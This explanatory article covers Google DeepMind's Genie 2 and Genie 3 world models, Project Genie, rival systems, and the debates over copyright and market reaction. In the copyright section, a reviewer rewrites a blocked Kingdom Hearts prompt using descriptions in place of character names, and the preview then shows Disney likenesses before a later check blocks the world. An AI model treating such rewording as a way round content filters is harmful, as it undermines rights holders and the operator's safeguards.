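Too much guidance makes images worse. In tests on the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, Huang and colleagues found that quality improved as they increased the strength, then declined as the images became over-sharpened. Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance made individual images clearer but reduced variety, and often produced saturated colours. Guidance also requires running the network twice per step instead of once, a drawback for a model that has to respond to a key press within a fraction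 of a second. Google has not published the strength it used for Genie 2 or said exactly which inputs it blanks out.

### Missing details

The announcement gives no parameter count for the transformer and describes the training data only as "a large-scale video dataset". It omits the hours of video, their source, the frame rate and the resolution. The Genie 1 paper, by contrast, gave enough detail for a reader to recalculate the number of training tokens.

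Google also hasn't explained how Genie 2 learned what the keys do. The team could have recorded the actions of an AI agent trained to play games, as Valevski and colleagues did for GameNGen. It could also have used a network to guess the actions, as VPT did, or inferred latent actions, as in Genie 1. It may also have combined these methods. Parker-Holder and colleagues do not mention latent actions, the central idea of Genie 1, so it is unclear whether Genie 2 uses them.

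The clips are weak evidence of what Genie 2 was trained on. TechPowerUp noticed that several closely resemble popular games, including *Assassin's Creed*, *Red Dead Redemption* and Sony's *Horizon* series, and thought the training set probably included footage of them. That may be right, but Imagen 3 generated most of the starting images, so the look of a world could come from Imagen's training data instead. The way characters move would be better evidence, because Genie 2 generates the movement itself.

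### What the clips show

Genie 1 learned mainly from side-view games. Genie 2's clips include first-person views, third-person driving and isometric scenes, which show the world from above at an angle, so the same key has to change the picture in different ways. In a first-person view, pressing W should make everything ahead grow larger, while in an isometric view it might move a small figure across a background that hardly changes.

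Characters in the clips burst balloons, open doors and shoot explosive barrels. Other characters move about and interact with the player's character. Further examples show water, smoke, gravity, reflections and coloured light. To show how quickly a designer could try out ideas, the researchers turned different pictures into worlds where the user flies a paper plane, a dragon, a hawk or a parachute. Google DeepMind also had its SIMA agent follow typed instructions in several Genie 2 worlds.

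In another set of clips, each row of videos begins with the same picture, but the human player takes different actions in each video. A recording of a real game shows only what followed from the player's actions, whereas a world model can return to the same moment and continue it differently. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from such counterfactual experiences. The clips do not isolate the effect of the actions, because each frame starts from random noise and two runs with identical key presses could also diverge. A fair test would repeat each sequence of actions many times or keep the noise the same. Bruce and colleagues measured how much random actions changed the result for Genie 1, but the Genie 2 announcement contains no such measurements.

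The researchers also published a few failures. In one, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. In another, a character who is supposed to snowboard does parkour instead. Nobody outside Google knows how common such errors were, and TechPowerUp suspected that the company had chosen its main clips to hide visual glitches.

### Memory and the one-minute claim

According to Parker-Holder and colleagues, Genie 2 can retain parts of the world that have left the view and draw them accurately when they reappear. Engadget later wrote, more cautiously, that the model could reconstruct part of a scene after the user had left it.

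How long this works depends on how much of the past the transformer receives. *From Pixels to States* (2026), a paper on world models as game engines, notes that video-based models keep nothing beyond their recent context unless developers add a separate memory. Google has not said how long Genie 2's memory lasts, but TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) puts it at around 10 seconds.

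Parker-Holder and colleagues write that Genie 2 can generate consistent worlds "for up to a minute", but most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Smith observed in Engadget's newsletter *The Morning After* that the image becomes blurrier and less coherent the longer a world runs.

These statements can all be true. Suppose half of the surviving worlds became incoherent every 20 seconds. One in eight would then last a full minute, and Google could accurately claim "up to a minute" although a typical world failed much sooner. Since errors compound, the real share might be smaller. When Google compared its models at the launch of Genie 3, it used the lower figure for Genie 2. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google's Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) reports that users could perform a small set of actions for about 10 to 20 seconds. This range is the better estimate of ordinary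 performance, and one minute is the best case Google claimed.

World models in general still have difficulty keeping a place the same when it is revisited. *WorldProbe* (October 2026), a benchmark, scored models from 0 to 10 on how well they preserved scenes, objects and textures on a return visit and how consistently their worlds changed over time. Most scored around 5 or lower. Rooms often kept their general structure, but finer details changed.

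### A slow model and a fast one

The published clips came from what Parker-Holder and colleagues call an "undistilled base model", which they used "to show what is possible". The version they could play in real time was a distilled model with lower-quality output. They do not give the speed of either version or show the two side by side, so readers cannot judge how much quality was lost.

Several press accounts did not distinguish the distilled version of Genie 2, which runs in real time, from the model in the clips, which does not. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes worlds that respond to the keyboard in real time, and ETCentric's *DeepMind Genie 2 Creates Worlds That Emulate Video Games* (2024) mentions a "real-time scene". TechTalks, however, writes that Genie 2 was not fast enough for real time.

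Google's later description of Genie 3 is also hard to reconcile with the Genie 2 announcement. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter called Genie 3 the company's "first world model to allow interaction in real-time", although Genie 2's distilled version had allowed it eight months earlier. They may have been counting only models that run in real time at full quality, but they do not say so.

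### Oasis, the model people could try

On 31 October 2024, five weeks before Genie 2, Decart and Etched publicly released *Oasis*, a playable world model that generates a world resembling Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and place blocks. Like Genie 2, it combines an autoencoder, a transformer and diffusion, and produces one frame at a time. According to Decart, Oasis runs at 360p and 20 frames per second on Nvidia's H100 chips and takes 47 milliseconds per frame.

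Decart and Etched explain how they tried to limit accumulating errors in Oasis, while Google gives no such explanation for Genie 2. They trained Oasis with Diffusion Forcing, which gives different parts of a video their own random noise levels, so the model learns to handle imperfect input. During play, the program adds noise in the early noise-removal steps, which makes the model less likely to copy small flaws from one frame to the next. It reduces this noise in the later steps so the model can recover fine detail from earlier frames.

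This kept the picture stable but did not give the model a long memory. Willison had noticed that a player who looked straight up or down would find a new world afterwards. When the model has only blue sky to work from, almost any landscape is a plausible continuation. Decart and Etched listed "limited memory over long horizons" among the model's weaknesses, along with fuzzy distant scenery and poor results from starting pictures unlike the training data. *Memory Forcing* (2025), which compared several Minecraft models, also found inconsistent scenes when it tested Oasis on unfamiliar terrain.

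| | Oasis | Genie 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Minecraft-like | Many kinds, from a picture |
| Speed | 20 fps | Real time only in the distilled version |
| Returning to a place | Often a different landscape | Same place redrawn in Google's clips |
| Public access | Live demo, code and a small model | None |

On paper, Genie 2 had better range and memory than Oasis, but the evidence for the two models is not equivalent. Anyone with a suitable browser could look for faults in Oasis, while Google DeepMind chose which Genie 2 clips to publish, so players could not check whether Genie 2 also lost its surroundings after a long look at the sky. Decart and Etched also released the weights of a version of Oasis with 500 million parameters, which researchers could run on their own computers. Decart has since turned to robotics, and its *Introducing Oasis 3* describes a successor that generates three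 matching camera views at once.

Willison introduced Genie 2 as "nothing we can play with". Google DeepMind released no public demo, code or weights, so outside researchers could not test the model. Genie 1 was also closed, but its paper included a recipe that three groups used to rebuild a small version. The Genie 2 announcement has no such recipe, so researchers could not reproduce the model either.

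## Genie 3: real-time worlds from text

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, eight months after Genie 2. The user types a description, and the model generates a world to explore at 720p and 24 frames per second. One prompt that Parker-Holder and Fruchter published is for a drone's view of a fast flight along a narrow Icelandic canyon, with a river at the bottom and moss on the rocks. A world takes about three seconds to appear, according to the show notes of MLST, a podcast that interviewed the two researchers.

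Google says Genie 3's worlds stay coherent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. Genie 2 needed a starting image, but Genie 3 accepted only text at launch, so users couldn't turn a photograph or game screenshot into a world, as TechTalks pointed out.

The Genie 3 videos are better evidence than the Genie 2 clips, which came from the slower, undistilled model. Google describes the Genie 3 videos as recordings of real-time play, though it chose which ones to show.

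Genie 3 researchers Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer later narrowed Google's claim that the model was its first real-time world model. In the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS that year, they called it the first "foundation world model" to allow real-time interaction at 720p and a steady 24 frames per second. The distilled Genie 2 is not a counterexample to this narrower claim.

### What came from Doom and Veo

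In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder explained how Genie 3 began. Genie 2 looked worse than the best video models and typically degraded after 20 seconds, so its developers teamed up with Fruchter, who had co-led Veo 2, Google's video generator, and worked on GameNGen, the Doom simulator. Parker-Holder also said that Genie 2's training data combined 2D and 3D environments, which the Genie 2 announcement had not mentioned.

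*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) begins its account of GameNGen's predecessors with GameGAN, which simulated Doom and Pac-Man using a generative adversarial network. In that design, one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training the two against each other is unstable. A later system, DIAMOND, used diffusion instead to simulate Atari games. GameNGen then adapted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to simulate Doom.

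Valevski and colleagues trained GameNGen on sessions they recorded while an AI agent learned to play Doom. The recordings included the agent's button presses, so the researchers did not need latent actions like those in Genie 1.

Its next-frame predictions reached a PSNR of 29.4, which Valevski and colleagues compare to the quality of a compressed JPEG. This corresponds to a typical error in a colour value of about 3.4 per cent of the full range. The figure measures single predictions, so it is weak evidence of picture quality after the model has been running on its own output for five minutes.

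In its announcement, Google compares Genie 3 with GameNGen, Genie 2 and Veo on resolution, domain, control, length of interaction and latency. The table below uses the same criteria, with figures from Google's publications, PetaPixel, TechTalks and The Guardian.

| | GameNGen | Genie 2 | Veo 3 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 320 × 240 | 360p | Up to 4K | 720p |
| Domain | Doom | Many worlds, from a picture | Any scene | Many worlds, from text |
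| Control | Doom's own controls | A small set of actions | A description of the clip | Navigation and typed events |
| Length | Many minutes | 10–20 seconds | 8 seconds | A few minutes |
| Real time | Yes, 20 fps | Only when distilled | No | Yes, 24 fps |

Genie 3's advance was to turn a user's description into a world that stays stable for minutes in real time. GameNGen had already stayed stable for that long in real time, but only in one game, at a much lower resolution and with a shorter memory. Veo produces a sharper picture than Genie 3.

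### About 42 milliseconds per frame

Google DeepMind's product page lists a range of 20 to 24 frames per second for Genie 3, which would leave about 42 to 50 milliseconds for each frame. A video generator can take minutes to produce a clip, but Genie 3 can't prepare frames far in advance because they depend on the user's choices.

Genie 3 has to generate 12 times as many pixels per frame as GameNGen, in slightly less time, with a history that covers 270 times as many pixels. GameNGen takes 50 milliseconds to generate a frame of 76,800 pixels and uses the previous 64 frames as context. A 720p frame in Genie 3 has 921,600 pixels, and one minute of history at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames. GameNGen ran on a single TPU, while Genie 3 runs on a cluster of them. Google has not said how many chips each user occupies.

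The history is the harder part. Google has not published how Genie 3 divides up its frames, but suppose it used one token for each square of 16 by 16 pixels:

- 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens per frame
- 3,600 × 1,440 frames ≈ 5.2 million tokens in a minute of history
- 3,600 × 5.2 million ≈ 18.7 billion comparisons per layer, if every token in the new frame is compared with the whole history

Genie 1 compares each position only with the same position in earlier frames. That shortcut would cut this to about 18 million, roughly a thousandth. It works well for a platform game, where the floor stays near the bottom of the screen. In a 3D world, a tree on the left of the screen a minute ago may now be on the right and half the size, and the shortcut would connect the two views only indirectly, through several layers.

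Developers can also save time by storing a transformer's intermediate results for old frames instead of recalculating them, compressing older frames more heavily, or having the model retrieve only the relevant ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that controllability and real-time speed "required significant technical breakthroughs", but they don't describe the breakthroughs, give a parameter count, or say whether Genie 3 is a distilled model.

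Google confirms that Genie 3 is autoregressive. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, a profile of Vincent Sitzmann, calls Genie the "logical conclusion" of work that combined diffusion with the step-by-step generation of language models. Oasis, the Minecraft-like model, was built on that work. Genie 2 was an autoregressive diffusion model, so Genie 3 probably is too, but Google's post doesn't say whether it uses diffusion.

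The user also has to wait for the network. In the interview with heise online, Parker-Holder described how a button press travels to the TPU cluster and comes back as a finished frame. Suppose the signal takes 15 milliseconds each way. The press arrives, on average, halfway through the frame in progress and waits 21 milliseconds for the next one to start. That frame takes 42 milliseconds to generate. The user sees the result after 93 milliseconds, more than two frames later, even though the picture is running at a full 24 frames per second. A faster frame rate would reduce the waiting and generation time, but not the 30 milliseconds of network travel.

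### Coming back a minute later

Suppose a user asks for a ruined Greek temple. A tree with a forked trunk stands to its left, and a clay jar sits on the steps. At 0:05 the user's character bumps into the jar and knocks it over. At 0:10 the user turns away and walks down to the beach, then looks back for the first time at 1:05.

With a memory of one minute, the model can now draw on everything since 0:05. The temple appears in only the first five seconds of that period, or 120 frames out of 1,440. The other 1,320 show a path and a beach. To draw the temple again, the model has to do several things within the 42 milliseconds:

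1. It has to establish that the temple belongs in the view at all. There is no map, so the user's position is only implied by the key presses and the scenery that went past.
2. It has to find the frames that show the temple and redraw what they contain from a new angle and distance. The old frames may show the tree from three metres away, and the new one needs it from forty.
3. It has to leave the jar on its side. Google's product page mentions this kind of recall specifically, with memory of changes from particular interactions lasting up to a minute.
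4. It has to let other things change. A gull that was flying past the roof at 0:10 should not still be hanging there.

If the user waits until 1:15, the last view of the temple is 65 seconds old, too old for the model to use. The model would still have the written description, since Google says each frame depends on it. It might draw a Greek temple in roughly the right place, but with a different tree and perhaps the jar upright. A user who had not looked closely the first time might not notice the changes.

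Whatever the model draws becomes part of its history. If it redraws the tree with a straight trunk, the newest frames show a straight trunk, and the model will probably keep it. Glancing back every 30 seconds would likewise keep the correct tree in memory for longer than a minute, as long as the model redrew it accurately each time.

Google illustrates the model's memory with three stills of a Greek temple, from 0:00, 0:20 and 0:40. According to the caption, the trees to the left of the building stay consistent as they go in and out of view. If the trees are visible in all three stills, they were out of view for less than 20 seconds at a time. The example supports a memory well beyond GameNGen's three seconds, but it doesn't test the full minute. Google published no success rate for return visits after 10, 30 or 60 seconds, which would be the natural way to measure this.

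Some accounts overstated Genie 3's memory. TechTalks wrote that it extends to several minutes, but that is Google's figure for coherence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* distinguished the two, reporting that the model remembers earlier details for up to a minute and keeps worlds consistent for "multiple minutes."

### Typing a change into the world

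Genie 3 also introduced what Google calls *promptable world events*. While a world is running, the user can type an instruction that changes the weather or adds an object or a character. The probability distribution for the next frame therefore has two more conditions than in a model controlled only by keys:

P(frame *n* | frames 1 to *n* − 1, actions 1 to *n*, world description, events typed so far).

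A key press moves the user's character or the camera. It comes from a small fixed set and can change with every frame. A typed event can be anything the user can put into words, and it happens without anyone in the world doing it. If the user types that a door opens, the door opens, even if the character is on the other side of the street.

Users can change some things in the world without a special key or an instruction. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Fruchter gives the example of a ball that starts rolling when the user bumps into it. The user presses only the key for walking, and the model predicts the ball's motion. Users can therefore interact with the world in more ways than there are keys, but they can't pick up the ball if no key or learned behaviour leads to that result.

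The difference may not matter much to a human player, but it matters for training an AI agent, which could watch many doors open in this way without learning how to open one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that the agent does not necessarily perform the events itself, and that the range of actions it can perform directly is limited.

Events are more useful for testing how an agent reacts. MLST's notes mention a deer running across the road, which a self-driving car must handle but which rarely appears in recorded driving. A researcher could run the same drive with and without the deer and compare the results. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call these "what if" scenarios. As with Genie 2's branching clips, a fair comparison would have to run each version more than once.

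Google has not explained how it trained the model to follow events, or how long an event stays in effect. Once an event has put a deer on the screen, the model can keep generating it from the previous frames. If the deer runs into the forest and the user follows two minutes later, the model no longer has the frames that showed it. Whether the user can still find the deer then depends on whether the model continues to receive the old instruction.

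### Storing the world or redrawing it

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call the consistency of Genie 3's worlds an "emergent capability". A model of this kind is trained to predict the next frame of a video. When a video returns to a place it showed earlier, using the earlier frames makes the prediction more accurate, so with enough such videos the model can learn to use them.

*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* makes a similar argument about GameNGen, which learned enemy behaviour, ammunition counts and projectile flight from gameplay, without explicit rules. The ammunition count is a weak example because it is always on the screen, and something out of view, such as a tree behind the camera, is a better one.

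However, "emergent" describes only part of the system. A transformer can't learn to use frames it never receives, so the engineers must have decided how much history to supply and found a way to process it fast enough. The model can then learn to use that history through training.

The alternative is to store the world. Gaussian splatting, for example, represents a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To colour a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and adds up their contributions:

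C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ ∏_{j<i} (1 − αⱼ).

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob *i* and αᵢ is how much of the light it blocks at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of blob *i*. The formula does not depend on earlier frames or on how long ago the user was last there, so a tree looks the same after a minute or a year, because its blobs have not moved.

Genie 3 can generate a world from just a sentence, while a splat scene takes its shape and colour from dozens or hundreds of photographs or video frames of a real place (Starling Lab, 2026). The Decoder writes that such methods depend on existing 3D data, but they usually work out the geometry from photographs.

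That advantage narrowed in November 2025, when World Labs, the company led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, released Marble, which turns prompts into 3D scenes that people can walk through in a browser. entropytown's *Why Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and DeepMind Are All Betting* (2025) identifies Marble's output as Gaussian splats. Marble accepts text, images or video, and designers can open the results in other creative tools, according to anneliesgamble's *AI for the Real World*. Users don't have to supply the geometry, because a model generates it once and stores it.

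Stored geometry is clearly better for a designer who wants to build a house and come back to it tomorrow. It guarantees permanence, two people can look at the same room from different sides, and showing the scene again takes far less computation than generating every frame with a large network. But a plain splat scene doesn't move. For a wave to break or a dog to run off, another program has to move the blobs, and that program needs a model of how waves and dogs move.

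Genie 3 generates its worlds frame by frame, so scenes normally change over time. Google's clips include rain, lava, animals and moving water, and the same network that draws the water also predicts how it moves. Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chipmaker Nvidia, predicts in comments quoted by The Decoder that learned models will one day absorb all the complexity of a conventional game engine, with no need for explicit 3D objects.

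But Genie 3 was weakest at dynamic scenes, which this argument depends on. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that more dynamic scenes tended to work less well. They did not exactly break down, but their motion tended to decrease. A street that gradually stops moving stays consistent by losing some of its advantage over a stored scene. Parker-Holder said the team planned to fix this.

The choice between the approaches depends on which failure matters more to the user. A walk through a storm can still be convincing if a tree changes shape, but an architect's model needs objects to stay the same. So does a game in which the player hides a key and returns for it ten minutes later. A developer could also combine the approaches, using geometry for the walls and a learned model for whatever moves.

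### The objection to predicting pixels

Genie and Marble both produce something for people to look at. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this is the wrong goal for a system that has to act. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards a world simulator in 2024, he called modelling the world for action by generating pixels "wasteful" and "doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. He was discussing Sora, but his criticism applies to any model that learns by generating images, including Genie.

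*Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, by animajumdar, illustrates the reasoning behind it with two examples, the leaves moving in the background of a scene and the exact face of the next person to come through an office door. No model can predict these details, and a robot crossing the room doesn't need them, but a model that generates images has to draw them anyway. On this view, the model would use its capacity better by predicting only the features that are both predictable and useful.

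LeCun's proposed alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *f* turns the current observation *x* into a list of numbers, and a predictor *g* uses these numbers and the action *a* to estimate the list for the next observation *x*′. Training reduces the error

‖f(x′) − g(f(x), a)‖².

If the encoder omits the leaves, the predictor is not penalized for failing to predict them. An encoder that turned every observation into the same numbers would make the error zero, so developers need extra measures to prevent this. These numbers are latents, as in Genie 2, but Genie 2's latents must retain the leaves because a decoder has to turn them back into a full picture.

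LeCun's company AMI is now developing models of this general kind to run physical systems. anneliesgamble describes the field as divided between models that predict pixels and geometry and models that predict an abstract state.

The Genie team has not answered LeCun directly, but Fruchter outlined a possible reply in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, but in doing so it learns a representation of language that is useful for other things. Fruchter argues that a world model likewise learns a representation of the world by predicting what happens next. On this view, the main value of generating pixels is the knowledge the model must acquire to do it.

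Diffusion resolves part of the objection, because a diffusion model can generate plausible leaves without predicting where each one will actually be. But it still has to use computation to draw them, so the criticism that this computation is wasted still applies.

Predicting images can be good enough to train capable agents, at least in simple games where the ball may be only a few pixels. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* reports that agents trained inside DIAMOND, which generated Atari frames pixel by pixel, achieved a human-normalised score of 1.463, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. This doesn't show that the same approach would work for a robot in a kitchen.

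Genie 3's realistic-looking water is limited evidence that the model understands physics. Semafor's *DeepMind’s new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) described a clip of waves hitting a barrier and spilling onto a street as almost indistinguishable from reality, but said the model picks up patterns from video and does not understand physics. Whether picking up such patterns counts as understanding is partly a matter of definition. It is more practical to test whether the model's predictions stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, and TechTalks reports errors such as people who appear to walk backwards.

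Such errors are a problem for training. TechTalks quotes Philip, of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who asks how agents could be fully reliable if the physics is wrong in the worlds they learn in. The researchers replied that Genie 3 cannot prove that an agent will work in reality, but that failure in the simulation can reveal an unreliable agent. This is a reasonable use. However, an agent might also fail because the simulated floor behaved unrealistically, so somebody would have to check each failure before blaming the agent.

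The dispute matters for Google's larger aim of training agents, but it hardly matters to people who want to explore a world, because they need the picture. To settle it, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks and the same amount of computation, then compare those that learned from generated images with those that learned from abstract predictions. Google's announcement includes no such comparison.

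### Limits at launch

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list five limitations. The narrow range of actions is the first. The others concern other characters, real places, writing and time.

Genie 3 had difficulty simulating several independent agents in one world, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter call an ongoing research challenge. The user supplies one set of actions, and the model generates everyone else's behaviour. Two characters who bargain or fight have to respond to each other, so an implausible move by one soon makes the other's next move implausible too.

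The model also could not reproduce real places accurately. Its demonstrations included Venice and ancient Knossos, but its version of Venice might include canals that don't exist in the real city. Legible text often appeared only when the user had included the words in the description, so a shop sign that nobody had specified could come out as meaningless shapes, much as in other image generators of the time.

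The model also supported only a few minutes of continuous interaction, and its worlds had no ambient sound. In 2026, Parker-Holder still listed ambient sound among the gaps between Genie and the real world, along with moving people and 4K resolution.

Google released Genie 3 as a "limited research preview" for a small group of academics and creators. The day before the announcement, Google had shown journalists a skiing scene and a warehouse, and The Guardian judged the picture quality to be on a par with Veo 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that the model's open-ended, real-time nature created new safety challenges and that they wanted feedback from the first testers. They gave no date for wider access. Subscribers could first try the model in January 2026, when Rivas and colleagues opened Project Genie, so for almost six months the public could not test how long the model retained objects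 that were out of view.

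## Project Genie: public access to Genie 3

On 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie, a web application that runs Genie 3, to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States. Before then, only testers chosen by Google had used the model. The plan cost $250 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) gave the price as $125, which may have been an introductory rate.

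Google called the application an experimental research prototype. Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, said in The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* that the company wanted to find uses it had not thought of. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Fruchter said early testers were exploring game ideas and that filmmakers wanted to try out settings. Parker-Holder imagined a teacher walking a bored class through ancient Rome.

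### One session, step by step

Rivas and colleagues name three models behind the application: Genie 3, the image generator Nano Banana Pro and the language model Gemini. Suppose a subscriber wants to explore a coral reef as a clockwork turtle. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, the help page, describes the steps:

1. At busy times the subscriber waits in a queue, then has 30 seconds to create the world.
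2. The subscriber describes the reef in one text field and the turtle in another. Google's *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips* recommends short statements and details of how the character moves. The subscriber can also upload a picture, preferably with the character in the centre and plenty of background.
3. Nano Banana Pro draws a preview. The subscriber chooses a first-person or third-person view and can add, change or remove parts of the picture, perhaps by asking for a shipwreck.
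4. Genie 3 turns the picture into a world after a few moments. The W, A, S and D keys move the turtle, the space bar makes it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turn the camera. A bar at the top shows how much of the 60 seconds is left.
5. When the time is up, the subscriber can download a video of the session, reuse the descriptions or start something new.

Genie 3 accepted only text when Google announced it, and the preview removes that restriction. The preview also lets users correct a mistake in a single picture before it carries over into the generated world.

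Users can "remix" a world from the gallery by building on its prompts, which generates a new world. The button for revisiting a world also generates it again from the same prompts, and Google warns that the results can differ. Users can keep a video of a place they find, but they can't save the place itself and return to it later.

### Why the worlds closed after a minute

Project Genie limited sessions to 60 seconds, although Google had said that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for several minutes. The company told TechCrunch that shorter sessions let it offer the model to more people, because an autoregressive model needs a lot of computation.

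Genie 3 has to keep generating frames for as long as somebody is in the world, even if that person stands still. A video generator is free for the next customer once it finishes a clip, and replaying the clip takes almost no computation. At 24 frames per second, a full one-minute session in Genie 3 takes 1,440 frames. If a group of chips serves one user at a time, it can host at most 60 one-minute sessions an hour, or 12 five-minute ones.

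The help page supports Google's explanation. Besides the queue, Google says that a generation may fail because too many people are using the service at once, and warns that picture quality may drop when the servers are busy. Creating worlds used none of the subscription's credits, so heavy users paid nothing extra.

The limit also ended each session before errors had much time to build up, though Google did not give this as a reason. Some errors may have been visible anyway, since in October 2026 the help page still listed pictures that darken over time as a known fault.

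Project Genie closed each world after a minute, whether or not the world was breaking down. Some writers mistook this session limit for how long the model could keep a world coherent. Naavik's *Project Genie and the stock markets category error* states that each world lasts a minute "before breaking down". Carcasole (2026) gives a similar account in *We’re Not at All in a Stage Where We Can Just Make*.

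According to TechSpot, Google said in a talk at the Game Developers Conference (GDC) in March that the first version of Genie 3 stayed consistent for only a few seconds and the current one for about a minute, after which the scene quickly turned into chaotic graphics. This contradicts Google's announcement, which gave a figure of several minutes. One minute is also Google's figure for the model's memory, so somebody may have confused the two. It could equally be a franker estimate of how the model usually performed.

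### Lag, lost paint and nothing to do

Rollerball, one of Google's ready-made worlds, is a good test of memory. The player rolls a blue ball through snow, leaving a trail of paint that should still be there when the player comes back. The Verge's reviewer, Jay Peters, found that the paint was sometimes gone when he returned. At other times the ball stopped painting for no apparent reason. In another world, Backyard Racetrack, part of the road turned into grass near the end of the session.

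A session lasts no longer than the minute of history that Google says Genie 3 can use, so the missing streaks of paint should still have been available to the model. If so, the model failed to find or redraw something it already had, and a longer memory would not have helped. Peters tried only a few worlds, so the review can't show how often this happens.

HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* called the application an impressive technical achievement compared with AI-generated imitations of Doom and Minecraft, which had almost no lasting record of their surroundings. Peters also thought it was better than some AI-generated worlds from the year before, but could not trust it to stay consistent from one moment to the next.

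Peters's main complaint was the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result, which made the worlds "basically unplayable". The delay was sometimes worse than in cloud gaming, where a distant server runs an ordinary game and streams the picture. Peters suspected the office Wi-Fi, but the delay persisted closer to the router, and Rivas and colleagues had warned of slow controls. At times the character did not respond to the keys and only the camera moved.

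Google says that pressing the space bar may reset a character that runs backwards. If a character in a realistic scene won't respond, Google recommends trying to make the scene look more like a game. This suggests that the model learned its controls better for game-like pictures than for photographs.

The worlds that Peters tried had no goals, scores or sound, so there would have been little to do even with perfect controls. Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at mBank quoted by Sherwood News, noted that users couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot, and called the product a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". Project Genie also lacked the promptable world events that Google had demonstrated in August 2025, so subscribers got a less interactive Genie 3 than the one announced.

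### Mario, Link and the copyright question

Peters had more fun imitating Nintendo games. Project Genie produced worlds resembling *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. In the *Zelda* world, the hero, Link, unexpectedly opened a paraglider. Peters thought the model had probably learned this from videos of the real game, in which players often jump and then glide.

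The paraglider is better evidence about the training data than the familiar look of some Genie 2 clips, because Genie 3 generated the movement itself. Rivas told The Verge that the model was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) went further, saying that Google had trained it on YouTube videos, mostly without permission. That may well be true, but Rivas's statement doesn't mention YouTube or permission, and "publicly available" means only that anyone can watch the material.

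Google blocked some characters from the start. Project Genie rejected a prompt based on *Kingdom Hearts*, a game series featuring Disney characters. When Peters replaced the names with descriptions, the preview showed near-perfect likenesses of Donald Duck, Goofy and others, but Project Genie then blocked the world from being generated. At least one check therefore ran after the preview and did not depend on names in the prompt.

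Project Genie generated Nintendo's characters at first. It likely treated Disney's differently because Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, which TechCrunch linked to the application's refusal to generate mermaids. Asked about the Nintendo worlds, Rivas said that the prototype was designed to follow users' prompts and that Google was monitoring it and listening to feedback. Shortly before the review appeared, Project Genie began refusing *Super Mario 64* worlds, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* reported the same warning for other Mario-inspired worlds.

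By then clips were circulating on social media. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that some showed Link, Mario and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog, and that copyright holders were having others removed. The *Kingdom Hearts* refusals show that the application had some specific safeguards against copying, although ScreenHub thought it had none.

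The episode raises the questions of whether a company may train a model on footage of other companies' games without permission, and who is responsible when the model produces an imitation. Rivas's reply suggests that the user is responsible, having typed the prompt. That argument is stronger when a user asks for Mario by name than when the model adds a paraglider on its own. Blocking prompts addresses only the imitations, since the model keeps whatever it learned from the footage.

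### The fall in game shares

On 30 January, the day after the launch, shares in several game companies fell sharply. Kachwala (2026) reported the afternoon figures for Reuters in *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*, and Peters gave the closing figures in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*.

| Company | Fall by the afternoon | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
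| Take-Two, publisher of *Grand Theft Auto* | 10% | 7.93% |
| Roblox, an online game platform | Over 12% | 13.17% |
| Unity, maker of a game engine | 21% | 24.22% |

Unity's shares fell about 28 per cent, from $38.40 to a low of $27.80, according to the prices in VGC's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie*, although the article gives the fall as 35 per cent. Nintendo's shares lost around 8.7 per cent and then partly recovered, according to Nintendo Life.

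Project Genie very probably triggered the drop, since shares in companies with quite different businesses fell together within a day of its release. The companies were also under other pressures. Sherwood News linked the drop to a wider pattern in which each new AI product set off selling in whatever industry it seemed to threaten, and added that high memory prices were already hurting hardware makers. In mid-February, it found investors still wary, although analysts had been calling the reaction excessive for two weeks.

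### Why a generated scene is not a game

Jason Schreier, a games industry journalist, blamed "a market that does not understand how video games are made", in a comment quoted by ScreenHub. In comments published by VGC, Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that games need to behave in a consistent, repeatable way, while the output of a world model is "probabilistic and non-deterministic".

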